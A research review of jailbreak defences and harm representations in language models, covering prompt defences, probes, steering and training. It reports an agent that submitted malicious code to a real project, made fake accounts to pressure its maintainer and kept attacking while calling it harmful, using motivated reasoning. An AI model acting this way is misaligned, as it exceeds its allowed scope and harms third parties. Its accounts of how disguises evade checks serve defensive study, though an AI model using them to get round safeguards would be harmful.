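The best results without extra training came from SAGE, a prompt Ding and colleagues designed to make a model judge a request and respond to it in one pass. The software puts the same instructions before every request. The model must look for explicit or implicit harmful content and for attempts to get around ethical guidelines. It must then break a complex request into its parts and check whether an innocent-looking task contains something harmful. If it finds anything, it must reply "I cannot assist with this request because",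 followed by the reason. If the request is completely safe, it must help.

With SAGE, the average attack success rate over the seven attacks was 5% for Gemma 2 and 1% for both Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1. CodeAttack succeeded at most 2% of the time. ReNeLLM and DeepInception never succeeded against GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. DeepSeek-R1 reasons before it answers, but without a defence, four attacks still succeeded against it 84% of the time on average. SAGE reduced this to zero.

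The prompt is also fast, because the model does not write out its analysis. Requests took 4 to 7 seconds on average, depending on the model, compared with 12 to 27 seconds when the model wrote a full response and then judged it. Two rephrasings by GPT-4o worked about as well as the original, so the result does not seem to depend on the prompt's exact wording.

SAGE had little effect on ordinary tasks. With SAGE, Qwen2.5 scored 71% on MMLU, one point lower than without a defence, and its score on school mathematics did not change. These benchmarks contain few requests that merely sound dangerous, so they are a weak test of over-refusal.

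The harmfulness scores show one larger failure. Against Gemma 2 with SAGE, GPTFuzzer had an ASR of only 18% but an average harmfulness score of 2.74. For the average to be that high, at least 43% of the responses must have scored above 1, even if all of those scored 5. All seven attacks also predate SAGE, so the results do not show how well it would work against an attacker who has read the prompt and disguises a request to get past it.

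SAGE relies on the model itself to follow the instruction to refuse. It is not strictly a self-check, because the model never gives a separate verdict that software could act on. Ding and colleagues tested how much this instruction mattered by removing the part of the prompt on how to respond but keeping the part on analysing the request. The average attack success rate (ASR) over ReNeLLM and CodeAttack rose from 0% to 87% for Gemma 2, from 0% to 58% for Qwen2.5 and from 2% to 15% for Llama 3.1. The researchers conclude that models do not turn their judgement into safe responses unless the prompt connects the two.

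Gemma 2 provides much weaker evidence for this conclusion than Qwen2.5 does. Under CodeAttack, 86% of each model's responses lacked a refusal phrase, but their average harmfulness score was only 1.16 for Gemma 2, compared with 2.98 for Qwen2.5. Nearly all of these Gemma 2 responses were harmless, perhaps because the model described the danger instead of refusing.

Removing the analysis but keeping the rules for responding also weakened the defence, raising the average ASR to 84% for Gemma 2, 28% for Qwen2.5 and 35% for Llama 3.1. This time the harmfulness scores rose too, to 3.58 for Gemma 2. For that model, a general instruction to refuse anything harmful was not enough without the analysis to direct it to the harm.

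### A model that carried out an attack it called harmful

A judgement-generation gap can also appear without a disguised request when a model works as an agent, using software tools to carry out a long task. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 by having it try to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model had internet access and that the cyber safeguards that normally accompany Anthropic's general releases were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations.

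The worst case appears in UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026). Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The institute reports that no real-world harm resulted.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the case at the institute with simulated tools and no internet access. During long tasks, software condenses a model's earlier work into a summary, and the model continues from there. The researchers took a summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test and that the internet was real. Then they either let the model continue or asked it about the maintainer and the limits of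 the test.

Once the researchers had added about four pieces of information, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. It still continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 pieces. When they also added a section with the instruction "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in only 3 of 25 runs.

Five of the other six models in the main comparison also frequently attacked in situations where they said attacking would harm real people. These were Claude Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The sixth, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack, which may have been partly because it suspected it was being tested.

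The size of the gap depended on the question. When asked just whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap. The replay also had no version in which the attack was harmless. Most models other than Mythos 5 answered that the attack would cause harm however much information the summary contained, so their correct answers may partly reflect a general tendency to call attacks harmful. This is less of a concern for Mythos 5, whose answers changed as it received more evidence.

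An automated self-check before the code submission might not have prevented the original incident, because without the added information, Mythos 5 usually did not classify the attack as both harmful and out of scope.

The timing of the question also matters. In the runs with all 16 additions, Järviniemi and colleagues asked Mythos 5 about the maintainer after every turn. As the task went on, it increasingly answered that the maintainer was simulated, although the evidence did not support this. A provider who asks only near the end of a long task may therefore get a worse verdict than one who asks at the start.

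The model's reasons for calling the maintainer simulated were often poor. For example, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, although many human programmers use such files. Every clearly invalid reason the researchers found supported the conclusion that would let the model continue. They call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training may have favoured models whose conclusions help them finish a task. Safety training may also carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but the researchers could not test either explanation because they lacked the necessary details of Anthropic's training.

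## What models represent internally about harm

When a model labels a request harmful and then fulfils it, it has information about the harm that does not stop the response. Researchers look for this information in the model's activations. If harmful and harmless requests produce reliably different activations, a self-check could use that difference to tell them apart. Disguising a harmful request in a way that removes the difference should then make both the self-check and the model's refusals fail.

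### Finding a direction and testing it

For each token, a model computes a list of several thousand numbers, which every layer updates. Researchers treat the list as a point in a space with that many dimensions. To find a direction for harm, they run the model on a set of harmful requests $D^+$ and a set of harmless ones $D^-$, record the activations $h(x)$ at one layer and one token position, and subtract the averages:

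$$v = \frac{1}{|D^+|}\sum_{x \in D^+} h(x) - \frac{1}{|D^-|}\sum_{x \in D^-} h(x)$$

They then usually scale $v$ to a length of 1. Suppose the list had only two numbers, and the averages were (3, 1) for harmful requests and (1, 1) for harmless ones. The difference is (2, 0), so the direction is (1, 0). A new request at (2.5, 4) scores 2.5 along this direction, because its second number is multiplied by 0. That score is closer to the harmful average's score of 3 than to the harmless average's score of 1.

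The subtraction picks up everything that differs between the two sets. If the harmful requests were all questions and the harmless ones all commands, $v$ would partly represent whether a request is a question. Researchers therefore also test a direction by steering, which means adding a multiple of $v$ to the activations while the model runs and checking whether its behaviour changes as expected. They can also remove the part of the activations that lies along $v$.

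Earlier researchers had used this method to find a refusal direction. Removing it made aligned models stop refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. But the experiment could not show whether adding the direction made a request seem harmful to the model or made words of refusal more likely whatever the request.

### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) distinguished harmfulness from refusal by comparing a model's activations at two token positions. In an aligned model's input, fixed markers after the user's request signal that the response comes next. The researchers recorded activations at the last token of the request and at the last token of the whole input, including the markers. They chose these positions because models refused far fewer harmful requests without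 the markers, which suggested that refusal forms at the marker tokens.

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* used undisguised requests. Harmful requests that the model refused formed one cluster, and harmless requests that it accepted formed another. The model's mistakes showed whether requests were grouped by harmfulness or by refusal. At the last token of the request, harmful requests that the model accepted lay closer to the harmful cluster, and harmless requests that it refused lay closer to the harmless one. After the markers that follow the request, the pattern reversed, and requests grouped by whether the model refused them. Of the neighbouring positions examined, only the last token of the request sorted both kinds of mistake by harm in every model.

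The reversal could also mean that the model misjudges harm at the later position. To rule this out, Zhao and colleagues appended "Could this user prompt cause harm? Answer 'Certainly' if it could, otherwise 'No'" to each request and steered the model while it answered. "Certainly" typically opens a compliant response and "No" resembles a refusal, so a push towards refusing should produce "No", while a push towards seeing harm should produce "Certainly".

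When asked whether a request about making a cake was harmful, the model answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction to its activations changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". Adding either direction made the model refuse harmless requests when it was responding to them instead of judging them. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two directions was only about 0.1, so moving the activations one unit along either direction moves them about 0.1 units along the other.

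When asked whether a request about making a bomb could cause harm, the model answered "Certainly". Subtracting the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "No", and so did adding the refusal direction. The refusal direction can therefore corrupt a verdict when the verdict word resembles a refusal. A self-check that asks "Is this harmful?" may be vulnerable to this error if it reads "yes" or "no", and is probably less vulnerable if it reads "harmful" or "harmless".

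A reader of the online version of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* objected that answering "No" is not the same as declining to answer. The researchers agreed that the "refusal direction" may work at a shallow level, by making words that express refusal more likely. This is a stronger objection to the direction's name than to the evidence about harmfulness, which rests on the change from "No" to "Certainly".

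Jailbreak prompts produced a low refusal signal overall, but some still produced a strong harmfulness signal. Zhao and colleagues used this to build a detector, Latent Guard, which labels a request harmful or harmless depending on which cluster its activations are closer to. They tested it on jailbreaks that had succeeded against the model using adversarial suffixes, persuasion or prompt templates. For Qwen2, 75% of the persuasion prompts were still closer to the harmful cluster, so Latent Guard labelled them correctly. Llama Guard 3, a guard model with 8 billion parameters, was right on 17.8%.

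Treating harmfulness as a single direction is also a simplification. Zhao and colleagues found that the harmfulness direction can vary between categories of harm, while the refusal direction is more consistent. *Harmfulness directions in Olmo* similarly reports that the categories in Olmo 3 7B share a structured space but do not converge on one direction. A direction computed from requests about weapons may therefore be a poor measure of harmfulness in requests about fraud.

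### After harmful fine-tuning

Zhao and colleagues also found that fine-tuning models to accept harmful instructions barely changed the harmfulness signal. This is encouraging for a provider that hosts customers' fine-tuned models, but a self-check works only if the model also reports the harm.

Kabir and Tiganj (2026), in *Behind Harmful Compliance*, tested harmfulness judgements in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B after three kinds of attack: supervised fine-tuning on harmful requests and answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded harmful responses, and editing the weights to remove the refusal direction. Their main comparison of the two training methods used only 64 harmful requests. All three attacks produced harmfulness scores close to the maximum. The researchers then asked the models whether harmful requests violated safety policies, whether a safe assistant should refuse them, and whether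 the requests sought usable harmful guidance.

The models trained with rewards answered about as well as the originals. Both models' judgements collapsed after supervised fine-tuning. Removing the refusal direction somewhat damaged Qwen's judgements but barely affected Llama's.

Typical fine-tuning services offer attackers supervised fine-tuning, so the result is evidence against relying on an untrained self-check. It is also consistent with the high attack success rate Jiang and Pan found when they put their questions to a fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B that had not been trained to answer them. A model may keep the internal signal after such an attack but lose the ability to report it. However, the two results come from different models and training data, and Kabir and Tiganj found that supervised fine-tuning changed the models' representations more than the other attacks did. Some of the collapse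 in Llama may also reflect general damage, since its accuracy on an easy science test fell from 73.9% to 42.4%, while Qwen's rose slightly.

Kabir and Tiganj also told the models to reflect on safety before answering. This lowered the reward-trained Qwen's harmfulness score from 5.0 to 1.0 on a scale from 1 to 5, but the supervised fine-tuned Qwen's score only from 4.8 to 4.1. They conclude that models lose their responsiveness to reflection along with their judgement. The Llama results do not support this, because reflection lowered both models' scores about equally, from 5.0 to 2.7 for the reward-trained model and from 4.9 to 2.5 for the supervised one.

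### Attacks that hide the harm

Some disguises do weaken the harmfulness signal. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) computed both directions from 300 harmful and 300 harmless requests, then measured where successful attacks fell along them in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They compared PAIR's automatic rewrites and CodeAttack's programming tasks with DAN ("do anything now"), which gives the model an unrestricted persona.

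The DAN jailbreak suppressed the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal intact, which matches Zhao and colleagues' account. PAIR suppressed the harmfulness signal while the refusal signal stayed active. CodeAttack suppressed both, so the model represented its prompts much like harmless ones.

The PAIR result is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction. If the refusal signal was active and the model still complied, then a strong signal along that direction is not enough to produce a refusal.

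Chua and colleagues then examined the model's activations while it wrote its response. They computed new directions from the first 32 response tokens, using harmful responses, harmless responses and refusals. Both signals returned strongly for DAN and PAIR, whose responses clustered with ordinary harmful ones. CodeAttack's responses showed only moderate signals. These figures are somewhat high because the researchers measured each kind of attack at the token where its signal peaked. A check at a fixed point in the response might find weaker signals.

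HARC itself is a training method that ties the two directions together. On a harmful request, it adds the penalty

$$L_h = \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{ref}})$$

where $p_{\text{harm}}$ and $p_{\text{ref}}$ measure how closely the activations align with each direction and $m$ is a minimum. With $m = 0.3$, for example, a request that scores 0.4 for harmfulness and 0.1 for refusal incurs a penalty of 0.2, all of it for the missing refusal signal. On harmless requests, the method penalizes any positive alignment. It applies the same penalties to the response.

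On Llama, HARC reduced PAIR's attack success rate from 47% to 6%, but CodeAttack's only from 35% to 29%. On Qwen, PAIR's rate fell from 75% to 14% and CodeAttack's from 42% to 34%. Chua and colleagues attribute the weak result for CodeAttack to the lack of a signal to amplify. Llama's refusals of harmless requests on XSTest, a set of safe prompts that often sound dangerous, fell from 10.9% to 3.5%. HARC offers little protection against a fine-tuning attack, since about 160 harmful examples were enough to undo it.

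A weakness of HARC's analysis is that the harmful and harmless requests came from different datasets, AdvBench and UltraChat, which differ in more than harm. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, avoided this by writing a harmless twin for each harmful request, with the same topic, grammar and output format. They placed both in the same role-play text and compared the average difference between the twins with and without it. If $r$ is the difference without role play and $\delta$ the difference with it, the retained share is roughly

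$$\rho = \frac{\langle \delta, r \rangle}{\lVert r \rVert^2}$$

For $r = (2, 0)$ and $\delta = (0.5, 1)$, this gives $1/4$, so a quarter of the original contrast remains in its original direction.

When role play made a model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse, the contrast stayed strong within the request but weakened at the markers that introduce the response. Steering the activations at those markers back towards their usual contrast restored refusals. Chowdhury and colleagues found this pattern across three model families. It is much better controlled evidence for the distinction between representing harm and refusing, at least for role play.

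### A prediction for self-checks

In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, changing the harmfulness signal changed the model's answer about harm. Suppose a self-check's verdict depends mainly on the same signal. An attack that suppresses only refusal should then leave the verdict correct, while an attack that suppresses harmfulness should produce the verdict "harmless". Chua and colleagues' measurements lead to these predictions:

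| Attack | Harm signal in the request | Harm signal in the response | Check on the request | Check on the response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAN | Strong | Strong | Catches it | Catches it |
| PAIR | Suppressed | Strong | Misses it | Catches it |
| CodeAttack | Suppressed | Moderate | Misses it | May miss it |

No study appears to have tested this directly by measuring the harmfulness direction and asking the model for a verdict on the same disguised requests. The closest evidence is Ding and colleagues' test of checks on finished responses, which included the same two models as HARC. As predicted, CodeAttack still succeeded much more often than PAIR against both models when the check was used. But the check pasted the response into a new prompt, which the model then read afresh. The check's misses may therefore reflect the difficulty of judging code more than the attack's effect on the original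 activations.

Results with SAGE, the prompt that makes a model analyse a request before responding, are evidence against a simple version of the prediction. SAGE stopped nearly all CodeAttack prompts, although they look almost harmless along the harmfulness direction. The information that they were harmful must still have been available to a model instructed to look for it.

The position of the instructions may explain this. A model's activations at each token depend only on that token and earlier ones. SAGE's instructions come before the request, so they can change how the model processes every word of it. Jiang and Pan's question comes after the request. Its tokens can draw on all of the request's activations, including details that the request's last token does not reflect, but they cannot change those activations. The prediction is therefore most plausible for a question at the end.

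Researchers could easily test this directly on an open model by recording the signal at the end of each disguised request, appending the yes-or-no question, and checking whether the verdict matches the signal. They could then add the harmfulness direction to CodeAttack prompts and see whether the model's verdict changes from "harmless" to "harmful".

### Clusters that could come from the topic

Jiang and Pan found the separation between harmful and harmless requests in a plot of the model's activations. They made the plot with t-SNE, which shows high-dimensional points in two dimensions and is designed to keep close neighbours together.

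The harmless texts came from GSM8K (school mathematics problems), SST2 (film reviews) and AGNews (news stories). Even a model that represented only topics would separate these from requests for bombs or malware. The attack templates were another difference, since none of the harmless texts had one. The plot therefore shows that the model distinguishes these collections of text, but harm is only one possible reason.

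*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) found that activations are more similar for texts from the same dataset (average similarity 0.751) than for texts from different datasets (0.662), so a plot of activations from several datasets will probably show some clustering by source. A more convincing plot would include harmless requests in the same templates, or harmless twins like those of Chowdhury and colleagues.

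Jiang and Pan also trained a classifier, LLM-Classifier, on undisguised harmful requests and, as harmless examples, general instructions from the Alpaca dataset. It uses a separate language model as an encoder to turn the request into activations, and a single added layer to turn those into a probability of harm. Across three encoders and four attack templates, the attack success rate (ASR) was between 0.1% and 1.1% in every case except refusal suppression with LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct, where it was 8.1%.

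This is stronger evidence than the plot, because three of the templates were new to the classifier. But the researchers report no false positive rate for these results. A classifier that flagged any request unlike an Alpaca instruction would also get a low attack success rate, but it would block many legitimate requests. Running a second language model also takes more memory, so Jiang and Pan preferred to train the original model to answer the question itself.

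### Probes that learn surface patterns

LLM-Classifier resembles a probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to find out what information they contain. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, found that probes for harmful requests can score almost perfectly without detecting harm. They trained probes on activations from seven aligned models to separate harmful requests from harmless instructions such as Alpaca's. Accuracy was above 98% on held-out examples from the same datasets, but never higher than 43.4% on new harmful datasets. One probe on Llama-3.1-70B fell from 99.4% to 0.4%, labelling nearly every new harmful request harmless.

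Further experiments suggest that the probes had learned patterns of wording rather than harmfulness. Naive Bayes, which only counts words and short phrases, also reached 84% to 100% accuracy on familiar datasets. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o make harmful requests harmless while preserving their structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes labelled between 63% and 92% of these harmless requests harmful. When GPT-4o paraphrased these harmless requests to remove the typical phrasing, accuracy recovered to between 83% and 100%. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest's safe prompts.

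Training for safety made little difference, since probes on base models and on aligned models failed to a similar degree.

The same paper also has a result that favours self-checks. When Wang and colleagues asked three of the aligned models to classify requests from two harmful and two harmless datasets, the models were 96.5% to 100% accurate and identified harm much more reliably than the probes did. However, the requests were undisguised, and the test did not include the safe prompts with alarming words that had misled the probes. A model that relied heavily on such words might also have done well.

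The probes' collapse may be partly a problem with thresholds. If a probe scores the harmful requests in a new dataset around 0.4 and the harmless ones around 0.1, it ranks them perfectly, but with a threshold of 0.5 it labels all of them harmless. The AUC, which measures only ranking, falls much less on new data. In *Latent Undertow* (2026), the best probe's AUC dropped from 0.998 on familiar datasets to an average of 0.918 when researchers held out each of 29 datasets in turn.

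*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) also found that a threshold set on one dataset does not suit another. Its probes clearly beat word matching on prompts designed to defeat word matching, but they lost much of that advantage on an independent set, where they flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. A probe trained on a base model ranked requests about as well on two models derived from it, one of them a chat model, although the harmfulness direction had rotated by up to 35 degrees. Some of the signal the probe uses must therefore exist before safety training.

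*When Benchmarks Lie* examined features, which are patterns of activation that a separate network had extracted from the models. Shortcuts that depended on particular datasets made up 28% of the features most useful for detecting malicious prompts in Llama-3.1-8B, and 44% of the top 50 in Gemma-3-27B. Most of the top features were not shortcuts, so the probes probably learn a mixture of harmful intent and cues specific to particular datasets.

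These criticisms also apply to Latent Guard, because it too classifies activations using labelled examples. But Zhao and colleagues tested it on harmless requests that the model had wrongly refused, and report that it handled them particularly well. A detector that relied only on alarming words should have failed on them. The twins in the role-play study are further evidence of a real harm signal, since topic and form cannot explain the difference between them. It is much less certain how well a detector can isolate that signal on unfamiliar requests.

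Asking a model to classify a request can make its internal harm signal easier to detect. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) added a short instruction after the user's request and applied a probe at the end of that instruction, testing each dataset with a probe trained on the others. On Llama-3.1-8B, an instruction to classify the input as malicious or benign raised the average AUC by 3.8 points. An unrelated fact or an instruction to read carefully did not help. Even an instruction to classify the input as "A" or "B", with no explanation of the letters, raised it by 3.6 points.

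Most of the gain seems to have come from the request to classify rather than the mention of malice. Gemma-4-12B also gained about 3 points from either instruction, but an unrelated fact helped it too. Qwen3.5-9B had little room to improve. David and Fomin do not claim that their probe detects harmfulness. The result suggests that a self-check question also changes the activations that produce the verdict, rather than only eliciting an existing one.

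### Judging and complying inside the model

Ding and colleagues compared the same model judging a jailbreak prompt and responding to it, and attributed the judgement-generation gap to a shift of attention towards harmful words when judging. Attention determines how strongly each token draws on earlier ones. The model's hidden states (activations) also differed between the two tasks. These differences are weak evidence on their own, because the two tasks use different prompts, which makes some internal difference inevitable, and the comparison does not show that the shift in attention causes the better judgement.

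Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, intervened on the model's weights instead. They collected harmful responses from a jailbroken copy of the model and estimated how much each weight $W$ contributed to them:

$$I(W) = W \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial W}$$

$L$ is the loss on the harmful response, which is low when the model finds that response likely. A negative score means that setting the weight to zero would raise the loss and make the response less likely. For example, if a weight is 0.2 and the derivative is −3, removing the weight would raise the loss by about 0.6. The researchers set to zero the weights whose removal would raise the loss most, except those that also mattered for ordinary tasks.

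Removing 0.0005–0.001% of the weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion, sharply reduced harmful compliance under several jailbreaks. Weights identified using one type of harm, such as malware, also affected others, such as hate speech. The models could still recognize harmful requests and explain their risks, so producing harmful content and recognizing it depend on partly different weights.

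The models still performed ordinary tasks largely as well as before, but they followed instructions less well and refused more harmless requests. Over-refusal cannot explain the whole effect, because harmful responses also fell sharply when Orgad and colleagues disabled refusal, and the models often produced incoherent text instead. The separation was clearer in aligned models than in their base versions. Fine-tuning on harmful examples largely restored the harmful responses, so the method would not protect a provider from a fine-tuning attack.

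### Adding steering to a safety prompt

If a model detects harm but does not act on it, strengthening the internal effect of a safety reminder might help. Zheng, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Guard*, tried this with Qwen3 models that write out their reasoning before they answer. (A method from 2023 has the same name.) Their prompt tells the model, before and after the request, to be responsible and avoid harmful content. They measured how this prompt changed the average activations on about 1,000 harmful requests, and used the change as a steering vector:

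$$v = \mu_{\text{with prompt}} - \mu_{\text{without prompt}}$$

When a user sends a request, the software adds the safety prompt and also adds a multiple of $v$ to the activations. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B. The first four rows give the share of harmful requests that succeeded, and the last gives the F1 score on XSTest, where higher is better.

| Test | No defence | Prompt only | Prompt and steering |
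|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench (plain requests) | 40.8% | 12.0% | 4.8% |
| PAIR | 53.0% | 7.0% | 3.0% |
| WildJailbreak | 44.3% | 16.9% | 12.9% |
| FORTRESS | 52.0% | 24.4% | 17.4% |
| XSTest | 0.861 | 0.925 | 0.893 |

The prompt did most of the work. Steering reduced the attacks further but gave back some of the prompt's improvement on XSTest.

Zheng and colleagues attribute the safety prompt's remaining failures to sycophancy, a tendency to satisfy the user despite recognizing the risk. They measured recognition by looking for words such as "harmful" or "illegal" in the model's reasoning. This method may overstate recognition, because the prompt itself contains the word "harmful" and a model could be repeating its instructions. The lower success rates also do not show what the steering strengthened, because the vector contains every average change that the prompt causes, which may include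 stronger recognition of harm, a greater tendency to refuse, or both. Zhao and colleagues' "Certainly" or "No" question could help separate these effects.

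## Training a model to answer the harmfulness question

A provider can train a model on the harmfulness question itself rather than rely on the model's existing ability to judge harm. Jiang and Pan, who presented their method MetaDefense at NeurIPS 2025, do this before any customer fine-tunes the model. The model judges whether the request is harmful before it starts responding, then judges its partial response as it writes. The first check accounts for most of the reduction in ASR. On LLaMA-2-7B, that check alone reduced the average ASR to between 1.4% and 7.5%, depending on the attack template, and adding the later checks reduced it to between 1.0% and 7.2%.

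### How the training works

Each training example for the first check joins a request, the question, the verdict and a response into one text. For example, a request for bomb-making instructions is followed by "Is this query harmful or harmless? It is 100%", then the word "harmful", then a response. The training minimises the usual fine-tuning loss over everything after the request, including the question.

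The loss weights the verdict the same as any other token. If the model starts with a probability of 0.5 for the correct verdict, the verdict adds 0.69 to the loss. A response of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.5, adds 69, so the verdict makes up only about 1% of the total. But the question has the same wording in every example, so the model gets thousands of consistent training signals about which word should follow it.

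The data consist of 5,000 harmful requests and 5,000 harmless ones. The harmless ones are general instructions from the Alpaca dataset, with their answers. Half of the harmful requests come with refusals and half with harmful responses. The verdict is "harmful" in both cases, so 2,500 examples train the model to write "harmful" and then comply.

This provides the harmful responses needed as training examples for the later checks. It also means that the training teaches the model to report harm without consistently teaching it to act on the report, so software has to do that.

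The software adds the harmfulness question to each request and blocks the request if "harmful" is the more likely verdict. The customer's fine-tuned copy of the model gives that verdict, so the provider's training is useful only if it still works after fine-tuning on the customer's data.

### The same question with and without training

Jiang and Pan tested whether the training was necessary by asking LLaMA-2-7B the same questions without the training. They then ran the standard fine-tuning attack on both versions, with news classification as the customer's ordinary task. The table gives the ASR for this experiment and comparable results from their main tests. "Ordinary safety tuning" is standard supervised fine-tuning for safety, without the harmfulness question.

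| Provider's training | Questions asked | Direct request | Prefix injection | Role play | Refusal suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 78.1% | 84.0% | 78.5% | 76.5% |
| None | Yes | 56.9% | 71.2% | 68.7% | 62.5% |
| Ordinary safety tuning | No | 40.7% | 79.7% | 67.4% | 72.3% |
| Ordinary safety tuning | Yes | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| MetaDefense | No | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
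| MetaDefense | Yes | 0.4% | 0.2% | 6.4% | 3.1% |

Asking the trained model the harmfulness question lowered the ASR by at least 72 percentage points, compared with 10 to 21 points for the untrained model. Jiang and Pan ran each experiment only once, but chance is very unlikely to produce a difference this large.

Ordinary safety tuning roughly halved the success of direct requests but barely affected prefix injection. MetaDefense stopped nearly all disguised requests, although neither method's training data contained any. For these templates at least, learning to give a verdict carried over to new disguises much better than learning to refuse.

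The untrained model missed most harmful requests and almost never flagged a harmless text, which suggests a strong bias towards answering "harmless". With the harmfulness questions, it classified news stories almost as accurately as the undefended model did without them (the largest difference was 0.4 points), so the check can have blocked only a few stories.

The model may have been able to tell the two apart despite this leaning. Its scores may have ranked the texts well but fallen below the threshold, as some probes' scores may have on new datasets. Jiang and Pan did not report how well the untrained scores ranked the requests, so we cannot tell how much of the gain came from better ranking and how much from moving the scores to the correct side of 0.5.

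Fine-tuning attacks can move scores in this way. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) trained probes on models' activations before an attack and applied them unchanged afterwards. With the largest attack, the AUC stayed between 0.750 and 0.995, so the probes still ranked harmful requests above harmless ones at least fairly well. But at their original thresholds, accuracy was 60% or lower in 49 of 72 tests. The same kind of shift could plausibly affect a verdict token.

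### An untrained base model is a weak comparison

LLaMA-2-7B is a base model, so some failure on a harmfulness question was expected. It also had little safety training for an attack to damage. Even when the customer's file contained only news stories and nothing harmful, 66.1% of prefix-injected requests succeeded against the undefended model. Jiang and Pan did not ask the untrained model for verdicts before the customer's fine-tuning. It may never have been able to answer the question, or it may have lost the ability when it learned to classify news and comply with harmful requests.

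An aligned model would be a fairer comparison. Most of the aligned models that Ding and colleagues tested judged disguised attacks well without being trained to answer the harmfulness question. But Kabir and Tiganj found that aligned models' judgements collapsed after supervised fine-tuning on harmful examples. An aligned model that wasn't trained on the question might therefore judge well before such fine-tuning and badly after it. If so, Jiang and Pan's conclusion would hold for aligned models too.

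They did train an aligned version of the same model, LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, and its attack success rate was between 0.0% and 2.8%. However, they didn't report results for asking that model the harmfulness question without the training. The result therefore shows that the training works on an aligned model, but not how much of the protection depends on the training.

### Learning about harm or learning to answer

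MetaDefense's training examples teach the model both which requests count as harmful and how to express that judgement when the question appears. Jiang and Pan emphasise the second. In their view, the model can already recognise harmful requests, and the training makes it use this ability when asked.

There is good evidence that base models already contain much of the information needed to judge harmfulness. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, probes on three base models separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUC of 0.907 to 0.944, only slightly below the 0.946 to 0.976 for the aligned models built from them. A simple classifier based only on which words a request contained reached 0.834 to 0.846, so part of this separation probably comes from vocabulary.

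The information also survives attacks that destroy refusals. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) describes three aligned models fine-tuned on 300 harmful requests and responses. Harmful requests then succeeded 97% to 98% of the time, yet probes on the models' later layers still separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUC above 0.97. The researchers trained new probes on each attacked model, so the result shows that the information was still there, but not that a judgement learned before the attack would still have worked.

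These results don't show whether MetaDefense teaches a model to report a judgement of harm it already makes or to form a new one. A probe also learns from labelled examples, so it may combine information that the model itself never combined into a judgement of harm. Training on ten thousand labelled requests could likewise teach the model to combine that information when it produces a verdict token. The model could also learn to tell the datasets apart instead of recognising harm, since the harmless requests all came from Alpaca and the harmful ones from another dataset.

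The most useful missing experiment would give a model ordinary safety tuning and then ask it the harmfulness question. This would show whether learning to refuse harmful requests is enough for a model to label them, or whether it must also be trained on the question itself.

The closest evidence comes from Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification*. They had three models that write out their reasoning before answering judge whether responses to jailbreak prompts were safe. They compared the original models with versions trained in three ways: supervised fine-tuning on safe reasoning and answers (STAR-1), reinforcement learning that rewarded safe answers to harmful requests and helpful answers to harmless ones, and verification training, which used only examples of judging whether a response was safe. The table gives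 F1 scores, which combine the share of a model's positive verdicts that are correct with the share of positive cases it finds.

| Model | Random guessing | Original | STAR-1 | Reinforcement learning | Verification training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 62.4 | 48.4 | 32.2 | 54.7 | 85.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 63.8 | 71.6 | 59.3 | 64.7 | 89.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 60.4 | 71.1 | 53.9 | 73.4 | 89.3 |

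Training on STAR-1 made all three models worse at judging harmfulness, and they scored below random guessing. It did make their answers safer. On the 8-billion-parameter model, it reduced the success rate of one set of jailbreak prompts from 48.4% to 18.4%. Training a model to answer safely therefore does not reliably teach it to judge harmfulness, but training it directly on that judgement helps a great deal.

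This makes it less likely that ordinary safety tuning plus the question would have matched MetaDefense. But the setting differs, because the models judged finished responses, could reason first, had a list of safety concerns to consider and faced no fine-tuning attack.

Part of the improvement may reflect agreement with Claude 4 Sonnet, which wrote the critiques for the verification training and also supplied the correct answers for the test. But that agreement cannot explain the poor results of ordinary safety tuning. When Zhang and colleagues used Llama Guard 3 for the correct answers instead, the 8-billion-parameter model's score still fell after safety tuning.

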